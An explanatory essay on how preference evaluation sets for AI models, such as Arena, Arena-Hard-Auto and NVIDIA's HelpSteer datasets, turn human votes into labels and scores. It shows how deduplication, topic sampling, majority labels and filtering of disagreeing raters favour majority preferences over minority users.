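# How evaluation sets for AI models come to count majority preferences as success

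## How preference evaluation sets are built and scored

A preference evaluation set is a collection of prompts, AI models' answers to them, and human judgments about which answers are better. Developers and researchers use these sets to score models on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a condolence letter or explaining inflation to a twelve-year-old. Many different answers to such prompts would be good, and people disagree about which is best, so researchers ask people to choose between answers and turn their choices into a score.

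The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. A rater is anyone whose judgment enters the set, whether a paid annotator or a volunteer on a website. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use pairs in *Chatbot Arena* because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading scale, but each of them can pick the better of two answers.

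They were describing their own website, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. On June 29, 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its leaderboards, which also cover images, video and code. On November 18, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 422 models based on 9,191,536 votes.

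Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year. Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, describes one company that tested 27 private variants. If a company then releases the variant voters liked best, it is designing its model to suit their preferences.

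### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose a tenant types "My landlord kept my deposit. Can he do that?" into Arena. Two anonymous models answer side by side. One says he almost certainly cannot, and drafts a letter demanding the money. The other says it depends on the lease, the state of the flat and the local law, and asks a few questions. The tenant votes for one of them, and the site then reveals which models they were. In the 2024 design, an undecided voter could keep chatting, or press "tie" or "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but a vote counts only if it is cast before the models are revealed.

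Some votes now come from people who did not set out to compare models. Since March 2026 Arena has turned one in ten of its ordinary single-model chats into battles, and the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that these votes have counted since May. People in the middle of a chat tend to send longer, harder prompts and more coding requests, so the mix of requests changed. The votes were also biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same maker as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

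Arena then filters the data. It drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, which accounted for just under 4% of votes in July 2025. It also thins out identical prompts submitted by many people, which removed about 10%. This deduplication changes whose requests count, as does the topic-by-topic sampling that some other builders use. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people whose voting looks statistically anomalous, because it considers such votes arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues had earlier sketched a test of this kind, which compares a person's votes with previous votes on the same pairs of models. Someone who consistently sides with an unpopular 5% might stand out in such a test, though someone on the losing side of a 60–40 split hardly would. Comparing a person's votes with other people's cannot distinguish unusual preferences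 from careless clicking.

The tenant's vote is now a label on an item. On Arena, it is normally the item's only label, because only the person who wrote a prompt votes on the answers. The data therefore doesn't show what other tenants would have thought of the same two answers. Prompts also almost never recur across model pairs, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page on a release of 128,287 such comparisons.

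Many other builders show each pair to several raters. When the raters disagree, the builder often stores only the modal label, the most common judgment. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects do this on purpose with their training data and treat the disagreement as noise.

Developers use labels of this sort to train reward models, which give answers numerical scores and are then used to train other models to produce high-scoring answers. Researchers also use the labels to check LLM judges, which are language models that pick the better of two answers in place of a human rater. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, for example, used GPT-4 as a judge. If researchers score a judge or a reward model by how often it agrees with the modal label, they count siding with most raters as being right.

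### From votes to a score

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of its battles that a model wins. It misleads when models face different opponents, since a mediocre model can run up a high win rate against weak ones. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each AI model one strength score and derives from it the chance of beating any other. If model A has strength $s_A$ and model B has strength $s_B$, then

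$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When two strengths are equal, each side has a one-half chance of winning. Only the gap between strengths matters, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the chances. To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the votes people cast most probable.

A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.405. Setting the left side to 0.6 and rearranging gives $e^{s_A - s_B} = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, so the gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5. Leaderboards usually convert this to the scale used for chess ratings, on which 400 points mean tenfold odds. According to the course site genai4a11, the conversion multiplies the gap by 400 and divides it by the natural logarithm of 10, which turns 0.405 into about 70 points.

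Gaps at the top of the board are much smaller than that. On November 18, 2026, the first model on the text leaderboard had 1,526 points, the second 1,521 and the fifteenth 1,491. By the formula, the leader should beat the runner-up 50.7% of the time and the fifteenth model 55% of the time. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, should win about 22 of every 100 votes against the leader. Real vote shares will differ a little, because Arena also adjusts the scores for the style of the answers, choosing to discount something voters respond to.

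Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes, and weights the battles so that models that appear more often do not count for more. It also publishes a margin of error beside each score, which measures how precisely Arena knows the average, not how much voters disagree. For a 60% win rate, the standard error is about five percentage points with 100 votes and half a point with 10,000, but in both cases 40% of the voters prefer the other model.

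### One hundred users, split 60 to 40

Suppose 100 tenants ask about their deposits and see the same two answers. Sixty prefer the blunt one with the letter, and 40 prefer the careful one. Gârbacea (2026) uses the same proportions in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, and warns that a model trained on the average of such judgments will learn to be direct and will suit the 40% poorly.

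Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a blunt answer to a prompt and 40 prefer a careful one. If the builder stores only the most common choice as the label, the item reads "blunt answer preferred", exactly as it would if all 100 had agreed. On ten prompts where the same people split the same way, a model that always answers bluntly scores 100%, while a model that always answers carefully scores zero, although 40 of the 100 people would choose its answer every time. Someone who had only the finished set could not tell that anyone had preferred the careful answers.

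Pooling the raw votes, as Arena does, lets dissenting votes affect the score. The blunt model wins 60% of the battles and finishes 70 points ahead, a smaller lead than if the 40 had agreed with the rest. But the score doesn't show that the dissenting votes came from the same people each time. A different 100 tenants, with no settled preferences, could each pick the blunt answer six times in ten on a whim and produce the same 60% and the same 70 points. The blunt model would disappoint each of them on about four questions in ten, whereas in the first group it disappoints the same 40 people on every question they ask. A single strength score per model can't distinguish the two groups.

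### Where a majority can take over

The example covers one question. Across a whole evaluation set, a majority can dominate the mix of prompts, the label on each item and the pooled ranking.

Because every vote counts equally, the most common kinds of request dominate the total. In January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, while Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each had less than 2%. Suppose two models are equally good in every language except one, which accounts for 2% of the votes. If the first model wins 90% of the battles in that language, its overall win rate rises from 50% to 50.8%. That gain is worth five to six points, about as much as the lead of November's top model. But the first model could have gained about as much by winning one more battle in every hundred in English, so a developer with a limited budget would sensibly work on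 English.

Even with a perfectly balanced mix of prompts, the labels can hide disagreement. A builder could collect equal numbers of questions from every country and trade, show each pair of answers to five raters, and still record every three-to-two split as if it were unanimous. A builder who kept every vote but pooled them would still get a single ranking of models for everybody, including the people for whom the second-placed model is the better choice. Prompt selection, majority labels and pooling have separate effects, so fixing one can leave the other two unchanged.

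The people who lose out are minority users, meaning those whose preferences differ from most users' on the items in question. They need not belong to a demographic minority. Gârbacea's examples include an engineer fixing live code, who wants a different explanation from the one a student wants, and people who differ over formality or detail. The same person may want a quick answer when idly curious and a careful one before a big decision, so they may be in the minority for one question and not for another on the same day.

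Across several preferences, most users can end up in the minority on at least one. Suppose users split 60–40 on directness, formality and length, and that a person's taste in one has no bearing on the others. Only about 22% of users (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are then in the majority on all three, and the other 78% are in the minority on at least one. This gives some support to Gârbacea's complaint that current training aims at an "average user" whose preferences match no real person's closely, although the 22% would be higher if the majority tastes tended to go together.

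All of this takes the voters as given, and on Arena they are the people who choose to take part. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes them as a community of "model enthusiasts". Reweighting can count some voters more heavily, but no later step can recover the preferences of people who never voted.

### The case for averaging

A developer who ships one model to everyone must choose which version to release. A hundred users' separate verdicts do not settle that choice, so the developer needs a single summary of how good each version is. If the developer can please 60 of those users or the other 40, but not both, pleasing the 60 is a legitimate aim, and a rule that favored the 40 would need considerable justification.

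Averaging also takes more account of minority preferences than it first appears to. Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that, with enough data and no limit on which scores the answers may take, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that tends to reward answers few people object to. Suppose the 100 tenants have a third option, a short answer with one caveat. The 60 rank the blunt answer first, the short answer second and the careful answer third. The 40 rank the short answer first, the careful answer second and the blunt answer third. The blunt answer beats each rival 60 to 40, for an average win rate of 60%. The short answer loses to the blunt one 40 to 60 but beats the careful one 100 to 0, for an average of 70%, so it comes first and everyone gets their first or second choice.

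This holds only for raw votes. If the builder first reduces the votes in each comparison to the most common one, the blunt answer gets a full win in both of its comparisons and ranks ahead of the compromise, because of the labeling rather than the averaging.

The average still faces two objections. Halpern and colleagues report an old criticism of the Borda count, that it favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Gârbacea calls a similar result "preference mediocrity" and would rather have models adapt to each user. That would change what a developer releases, though even an adaptive model needs some default behavior for a new user.

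A vote also does not record how much depends on it. The blunt answer would win by 70 points even if the 60 tenants saved only ten seconds of reading, while several of the 40 had leases that do allow the deduction and would have sent their landlord a letter making a false claim.

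## How removing duplicates and grouping topics change whose requests count

If every vote counts equally, a request influences the score in proportion to the number of people who make it. Builders of evaluation sets often change this weighting before computing the score. They may delete repeated prompts, or sort prompts into topics and take the same number from each. If people make the same request $n$ times and the builder keeps $k$ copies, each of those votes counts, on average, as $k/n$ of a vote, while a request that only one person makes still counts as a full vote.

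Arena's correction for how often each model appears does not balance the mix of prompts, which depends on who uses Arena, what they type and what Arena deletes.

### Arena's cap on repeated prompts

Arena introduced its first published rule on repeated prompts in May 2024. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, explained that greetings were taking up too much of the data because many first-time users open with "hello" or something similar. They took the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 texts that were mostly greetings in different languages, and cut each to 25 occurrences. This removed 8.6% of the votes. They also published the vote data with the duplicates tagged, so others could compute the ranking with or without them.

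Suppose 1,000 people make one request and 20 people make another. Without a cap, the common request has 50 times the influence of the rare one. With a cap of 25 copies per request, the ratio falls to 1.25 to 1, and each of the 1,000 people has one-fortieth the influence of each of the 20. If the builder keeps only one copy of each request, the two requests count equally.

Arena has since changed the rule, according to its changelog entry of July 14, 2025. It now finds repeats with a hash, a short code computed from the text that is the same for identical prompts. It counts the top 0.5% of prompts as high-frequency, keeps a limited number of copies of each and discards the rest. The entry doesn't include the limit, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for today's leaderboard. In January 2026 Arena extended deduplication to its text-to-image and video leaderboards. According to Arena's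 *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company logs all changes to its methods, and the log contains no further change to this rule up to October 26, 2026.

This rule removes a tenth of all votes, which is enough to matter. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles on the repeated prompts that Arena discards and exactly half of the others. With all votes included, it would win 51% of the time and lead an average opponent by seven points, which is more than the lead of November's top model. With the repeats removed, it would be level with that opponent.

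Newcomers most obviously lose influence. A person who types "hello", votes once and leaves will probably have no effect on the ranking. It is hard to argue that thousands of such votes should help decide which model is best, although each may have meant something, since one model's greeting can be warmer or more concise than another's.

Capping duplicate prompts favors people whose wording nobody else uses. A hash only catches identical text, so two tenants who describe the same deposit dispute in their own words are both counted. The cap therefore reduces the weight of short, formulaic messages but not of most common needs. Thousands of people asking for help with a cover letter would still count in full if each pasted in a different job advertisement.

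Capping duplicates can either raise or lower a small language's share of the votes. Suppose a language has 400 votes on Arena, 100 of them on the same greeting, while English has 100,000 votes, 5,000 of them on "hello". Capping each text at 25 votes removes 19% of the small language's votes and about 5% of the English ones, so the small language's share falls. If its greeting had occurred only 20 times, it would have lost no votes and its share would have grown. The effect depends on how much of a language's traffic consists of a few very common texts, which may be a large part for a language with many new users.

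Greetings are only part of what people repeat. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The analysts counted two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, had a similarity of at least 0.7, which is a looser test than matching hashes. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data, well below the 10% of votes that Arena's current rule removes, so other repeated prompts probably account for most of the removed votes.

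Some repeats were "tester" prompts, such as asking how many r's are in "strawberry", which people used to see whether new models would get them wrong. These prompts surged in the week of August 8, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Other repeats came from individual users who typed a prompt, voted, and then tried the same prompt on two new models. When the analysts excluded repeats by the same person on the same day, the share of unique prompts rose from 65% to 80%.

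Whether a cap is fair depends partly on how many people sent the requests. If 40 people each ask about strawberries once, a cap of 25 takes influence away from some of them. If one person asks 40 times, the same cap limits how far that person can outvote everyone else. A rule that counts texts treats both cases the same. A builder who can recognize returning users could tell the cases apart by counting people, and could limit how many votes each person casts on a prompt.

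### Copies of an answer and repeats of a request

Removing duplicate requests is different from removing duplicate answers, though the two are easy to confuse. If an evaluation were an election, the answers would be the candidates and the people judging them would be the voters. Entering the same candidate four times shouldn't give anyone an advantage, but four voters who want the same thing should still have four votes.

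The earlier example of 100 tenants and three answers shows how copies of an answer can distort a result even when no tenant changes their mind. The short answer came first with an average win rate of 70%, and the blunt answer had 60%. Suppose the builder adds three more blunt answers that differ from the first by a word or two, and that tenants choosing between two blunt answers pick either one half the time. Each blunt answer now gets 50% against its three near copies and 60% against the short and careful answers, for an average of 54%. The short answer gets 40% against each of the four blunt answers and 100% against the careful one, for an average of 52%, which puts it behind the blunt answers.

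The remedy is to count the copies together as one opponent. If each blunt answer counts as a quarter of an opponent, the short answer's score returns to 70%, and the blunt answers score about 57%.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply this idea to reward models. They prove that adding a near copy of an answer can substantially change the scores the standard fitting method produces. Their method gives each answer a weight $w$ equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A comparison between answers $x$ and $y$ then counts in proportion to $w(x) \times w(y)$.

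Procaccia and his coauthors illustrate the weights with a square that has answers at three of its corners. The answer at the top right has 37.5% of the weight. When a near copy is added beside it, the two together have 42%, and the other answers lose only a few points in total. They prove that with these weights a close enough copy has almost no effect on the scores. The proof assumes that each person values similar answers similarly, and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair.

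They also ran a small experiment with one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model fitted in the standard way scored romantic descriptions highest. After the researchers added near copies to the data, it scored descriptions of art highest. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the copies. Procaccia and colleagues chose this case to show that the problem can occur. They say it does not establish how often near copies cause trouble in practice, and an experiment with simulated raters and a single prompt could not do so.

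None of this justifies deleting repeated requests. A near copy of an answer adds almost no information about what people want, but when a second person makes the same request, the model will serve one more person well or badly. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes directly against the spirit of social choice theory, the study of voting rules. They still think evaluators should ignore them, because otherwise whoever supplies the most prompts on a subject decides which models look good.

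Whether to remove duplicates depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to know how many users will be satisfied needs requests in the same proportions as people make them, but the thousandth vote on "hello" is nearly useless to a developer looking for a model's weak spots. A leaderboard presented as a measure of human preference is closer to the first case, and its operators should have a reason for every voter they leave out.

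### How Arena-Hard selects its prompts

Sampling by topic changes the weights much more than Arena's cap does. The best-documented example is Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 prompts on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, the automated pipeline that chose the prompts.

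The researchers began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. They used clustering software to group the rest by meaning into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. This left more than 500 topics, of which they picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each.

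About seven in eight topics therefore could not get into the test, and each topic that did makes up 0.4% of it, however many people had asked about it. Arena's original post on the pipeline gives a stricter cutoff for topics, an average of six points. Physics problems averaged 5.0 and image processing with the OpenCV software library averaged 5.5, so both meet the paper's cutoff but not the post's.

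Six points out of seven is hard for an ordinary request to reach. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, only 17.9% scored that high. A request for a condolence letter requires little technical accuracy or problem-solving, so it would probably get five points at most. "My landlord kept my deposit. Can he do that?" is a real-world question that requires some legal knowledge, but it is neither complex nor specific and would score even lower.

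Greetings averaged 2.7 points and questions about US presidents 3.2. Other low-scoring topics included "Flirty Texting Strategies" and "Design Styles and Influences". A question about who was president in 1975 has one right answer, and almost any model will give it, so leaving it out loses little. But people disagree about what a good answer on flirting or design looks like, and a builder interested in the range of human preferences would want to keep those topics. Li and colleagues concede that their seven qualities may favor technical subjects.

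The designers have good evidence that the selection does what they wanted. They compared the resulting ranking of 20 models with Arena's human ranking, using a measure that reaches 100% when both rankings confidently put every pair of models in the same order. Arena-Hard-Auto got 84.2%, while two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from Arena got 57.5% and 66.1%. The random prompts are more like what people actually ask, but they scored lower because a judge's verdicts on easy prompts are noisy and 500 prompts are too few for the noise to average out.

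However, this test used Arena's English-only human ranking, so it couldn't show whether Arena-Hard-Auto predicts what speakers of other languages prefer. That ranking also pools all the votes, so the test couldn't show whether the benchmark works equally well for different groups of English speakers. A benchmark that reproduced the majority's ranking perfectly would have scored 100% even if it suited a minority badly.

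Arena applied a similar standard when it chose the judge. On some coding questions, Claude 3 Opus favored the answer that would teach the user more, while GPT-4-Turbo favored the more practical one. Arena considered both views valid but thought GPT-4-Turbo's was probably closer to what "the average user" would think. A student learning to program might well have preferred the answers Claude chose.

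Later versions filled some of the gaps. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a page about the project's software, lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0. Creative writing therefore makes up a third of the prompts, regardless of how often users request it. The research group Cohere Labs made a multilingual version, m-ArenaHard. Hugging Face's *m-ArenaHard* page shows 500 prompts per language, and *Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, a guide to such test sets, reports that Cohere Labs translated them from the English originals. The Czech version can test how well a model answers in Czech, but its questions came from English speakers, so it still leaves out requests that are common in Czech and rare in English.

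### Equal shares for unequal topics

Taking the same number of prompts from each topic sometimes protects minorities, but it can also reduce their share of the evaluation set. Suppose group A writes 70% of the prompts on a website, spread over 70 topics, and group B writes the other 30%, all on five other topics. If the builder samples all 75 topics equally, group B's share falls from 30% to about 7%.

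That is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose the first of two models wins 55% of the battles on group A's prompts but only 30% on group B's. On the original set of prompts, it wins 47.5% of the time and finishes 17 rating points behind. After equal sampling by topic, with everyone's preferences unchanged, it wins 53.3% of the time and finishes 23 points ahead.

Now suppose that group B's prompts cover more topics. With 30 topics, it gets 30 of 100 shares, exactly its share of the prompts. With 70 topics it gets half of the evaluation set, and with 140 it gets two-thirds. In general, if the groups have $t_A$ and $t_B$ topics, group B's share is

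$$\frac{t_B}{t_A + t_B}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of people in each group. A group gains when its share of the topics is larger than its share of the prompts, which happens when its members ask about many different things. A large group with one pressing concern loses influence. A small group whose members all need help with the same disability benefit form would also lose influence, unless its share of the prompts was already smaller than one topic's share.

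Which users' requests are divided into many topics also depends on the builder's software. Clustering programs have settings for how finely to divide the prompts. A fine setting might split programming into 300 topics, by language and type of bug, and leave questions about religion in a single one. A coarser setting would shift weight back toward religion. If the embeddings represent some languages poorly, the software might also group all the prompts in one of those languages together, whether they concern cooking or contract law. Some programs, including HDBSCAN, which BenchBuilder uses, leave prompts unassigned when they don't resemble enough others. A builder who samples only from named topics would then lose the most unusual requests.

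A builder can check whose requests gain or lose weight by comparing each group's share of the prompts before and after sampling, and by repeating the clustering with different settings. If the ranking of models changes with the settings, it partly reflects an arbitrary choice. If the builder does not know who wrote the prompts, language or subject can serve as a rough proxy for group membership.

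### Choosing prompts that separate models

BenchBuilder's selection criteria are partly meant to help a benchmark tell similar models apart, which makes it more useful to developers. Li and colleagues call this separability and measure it as the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Arena-Hard-Auto reached 87.4% at a cost of about $20 per model, compared with 22.6% for the older MT-Bench. Arena has pursued the same goal on its live site with its Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025. This leaderboard uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, which Arena credits with separating models more sharply. The other prompts still count in the general ranking, which Arena has kept.

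Selecting prompts that clearly separate models can remove the prompts on which people disagree. Suppose 95% of people prefer the first model's answer to one prompt, and 60% prefer its answer to another. About five votes on the first prompt are enough to distinguish the result from an even split with the usual 95% confidence, while the second takes nearly 100. On a third prompt, half the people strongly prefer one answer and half the other, so no number of votes will separate the models. A builder with a limited budget has good reason to keep the first prompt and drop the third, even though either model's answer to the third would disappoint half the users.

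Many prompts fail to separate models simply because both answers are fine. Dropping those prompts saves money and loses little information. But a pooled result can also be near 50% because groups of raters prefer different answers, and the pooled figure alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tested a way to reduce the need for human ratings by putting the most informative prompts first. For each prompt, they measured how much two models' answers differed, using the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, and ranked the prompts from most to least different. Up to ten people then judged each comparison. For two sizes of the model Flan-T5, the top fifth of the ranking had 54% fewer ties than a random selection. The reduction was 22% for two sizes of another model, Dolly, and smaller still for some pairs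 of unrelated models. In one comparison, ties rose slightly.

In this study, a tie could mean that raters found both answers equally good or equally bad, or that their votes were evenly or almost evenly split. Raters agreed only about 70% of the time on average, so splits cannot have been rare. A ranking that pushes ties to the bottom will therefore tend to push contested prompts down too. It won't move all of them down, because it is based on the answers rather than the votes, and a blunt answer and a careful one may differ enough to put their prompt near the top.

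Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method may underrepresent some kinds of prompts, and they recommend using it to decide what to annotate first, not what to exclude. But a builder who runs out of money after annotating the first fifth of the prompts has still excluded the rest. As a modest safeguard, the builder could spend part of the budget on randomly drawn prompts, which would at least show how often raters split on those ranked last.

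### A rating that repetition cannot move

Prompt selection also affects what developers work on next. Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated this with imaginary models and prompts. Each model had a level of ability in several unrelated skills, and each prompt called for a mixture of them. In each round, they added a new model chosen to get the highest possible rating.

The simulation first used Elo ratings, which, like Bradley–Terry scores, reflect average performance across all the prompts. Suppose half of the prompts call for coding, 30% for writing and 20% for translation. One unit of improvement in coding then adds 0.5 to a model's average advantage, and the same improvement in translation adds 0.2. Developers who care only about the rating will put all their effort into coding. In the simulation, the models likewise became steadily more specialized over 32 trials in whichever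 skills were overrepresented in the initial prompts.

In a second version, the researchers also added a prompt in every round, choosing from 64 candidates the one that best separated the existing models. The specialization got worse because successive models had come to differ most in the favored skill. Prompts that called for that skill therefore separated them best, and adding those prompts made the skill even more common. If something similar happens in reality, choosing prompts that best separate models will make the most common kinds of request more dominant over time, even if no one intends it.

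This is a simulation, and real developers have goals besides a rating, as well as customers who complain when translation gets worse. But the mechanism requires only a rating based on averages and a developer who wants to raise it.

Liu and his coauthors instead compute ratings from a game with three players. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model. The king scores when its model gives the better answer. The rebel scores when the king's model loses, and pays a penalty for picking the same model as the king. The player who picks the prompt scores whenever one answer beats the other. The researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only their own. They then rate each model by how well it would do against the other players' equilibrium choices.

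Repeating a prompt can change the result, even though it gives the players no new options. Games of this kind usually have many equilibria, and ordinary ways of choosing among them are sensitive to copies. If the set contains one copy of prompt A and 99 copies of prompt B, the usual starting point puts 99% of the weight on B. The researchers devised a measure that accounts for copies, so the starting point puts half the weight on each prompt.

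Liu and his coauthors compared Elo with equilibrium ratings on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, using 17 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the models tested, and it ranked first. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo ranking had dropped sharply, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even after 500. Gemini may have favored its own answers, and the researchers warn against using the results to judge the models. Any such bias matters less when comparing the rating methods, since both used the same judge.

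Replacing Arena's method with this one would be hard because it needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. In this small test, that meant more than half a million judgments by the LLM judge. Arena's users provide one vote on one pair. The researchers report that their method can handle tens of thousands of prompts but only tens of models, far fewer than Arena ranks.

Equilibrium weighting would also protect rare skills better than it would protect minority users. It gives a request made by a million people no more weight than a request made by one person, which is useful for finding a model's weaknesses but misleading as an estimate of how many people the model will please. If a builder averaged human votes for each prompt, a question on which half the users wanted the blunt answer and half wanted the careful one would count as a draw. The player who picks the prompt gains nothing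 from a draw, so the equilibrium would give that question little or no weight.

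## How several judgments become one label

Arena collects one vote per pair, so it has no disagreement to settle at this stage. A builder who shows the same pair to three or five raters must decide what to record when they disagree.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe the usual ways to turn several judgments into one label. The most common, according to *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), is to take a majority vote and discard the other judgments. Raters may also talk through their disagreement, or an extra person may settle it. Some builders leave out items on which raters disagree too much. All these methods assume that each item has one true label and that disagreement obscures it. Kraus and Kroll accept that assumption for counting how often a name appears in a document, but not for deciding what makes a good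 meeting summary.

If raters use a numerical scale, the builder can also average their ratings, with or without removing outliers first. The choice of method can change the label. Suppose five raters compare two answers on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the first) to +3 (strongly prefer the second), and their ratings are −2, −2, +2, +2 and +3.

| What the builder does | What the set records |
|---|---|
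| Takes a majority vote | Second answer preferred |
| Averages all five ratings and rounds | +1, second answer slightly better |
| Averages the three closest ratings and rounds | +2, second answer better |
| Drops items whose ratings span more than two points | Nothing |

An even number of raters can also tie. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on half of the items, so their joint label there depended on a tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels had opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the items. Even when the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

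Many of these reversals cancel out in a ranking. When Jha ranked six models by each group's labels, the order was the same. But switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and Jha estimates that this would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time. The choice of group matters more when someone uses the labels one at a time, for instance to check an LLM judge. Three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers four to seven percentage points more often than with the experts, so a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on which group supplied the labels.

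### HelpSteer3-Preference, step by step

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) released HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of 40,476 comparisons for training reward models. Their paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, explains how they turned the judgments of more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions into labels.

Three to five raters judged each pair independently on the scale from −3 to +3, which has no zero, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Raters could also declare both answers invalid, and the researchers removed an item if even one rater did so. For each remaining item, they kept the three ratings closest together. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the item, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.

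For ratings of −2, −2, +2, +2 and +3, the three closest to each other are +2, +2 and +3. They span one point and average 2.33, so the label is +2, a clear preference for the second answer. Two of the five people clearly preferred the first answer, but the label is the same as if all five had chosen +2.

Whether a contested item is kept depends on how many people rated it. Ratings of −2, +2 and +2 span four points, so the item is excluded. With five raters, the limit on spread never excludes an item. Every rating is positive or negative, so at least three of the five must be on the same side, and two ratings on the same side are never more than two points apart. Asking more people about a divisive question therefore gives it a label rather than showing that people disagree about it.

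The procedure also makes every item used in training look unanimous, because the three remaining ratings all favor the same answer. Those ratings can favor different answers only if each is −1 or +1, since any other mix of positive and negative ratings spans more than two points. Their average is then one-third of a point above or below zero, which rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues publish the items labeled zero but do not train reward models on them.

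Leaving out items with a label of zero probably removes a larger share of the non-English items than of the English ones. Labels in the multilingual part of the set cluster around zero, while those for general, science and coding prompts cluster around −2 and +2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual raters, who worked for a different vendor, hedged more, or that their prompts were easier.

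The finished set has a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. But filtering alone could produce a perfect score. If five raters tossed coins to choose between −2 and +2, at least three would match on every item, and the builder would keep three that matched. Real raters agree much more often than coin tosses would, but we can't tell from a score calculated after filtering how often they disagreed beforehand.

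### HelpSteer2 and its discarded annotations

The procedure grew out of an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 raters, all based in the United States, scored individual answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. The researchers assigned three raters to each sample and added two more if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. Samples had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two. The researchers then kept the three raters who agreed most and removed the samples on which those three were still more than two points apart, about 10% of the total.

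In total, the researchers and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations. Reducing five raters to three removed only about 12% of them, and dropping samples removed roughly another tenth. The rest must have been removed by other checks, which included discarding the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. This is harsher than outvoting a rater on one item, because someone with unusual but steady tastes could lose every judgment they made. Arena's exclusion of statistically unusual voters raises the same problem.

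Wang and colleagues filtered the data because noisy ratings can make it harder for a reward model to learn what deserves a high score, and because their early tests suggested that agreement among raters was crucial for training. They acknowledged that people can also disagree because their preferences differ, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data.

Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first batch to 0.706 after a series of improvements, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Some of the first increase was a real gain, because the researchers clarified their guidelines, including how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. But they also kept the three raters whose scores were closest and removed raters who often disagreed, which would have raised the figure even if nobody had rated more carefully.

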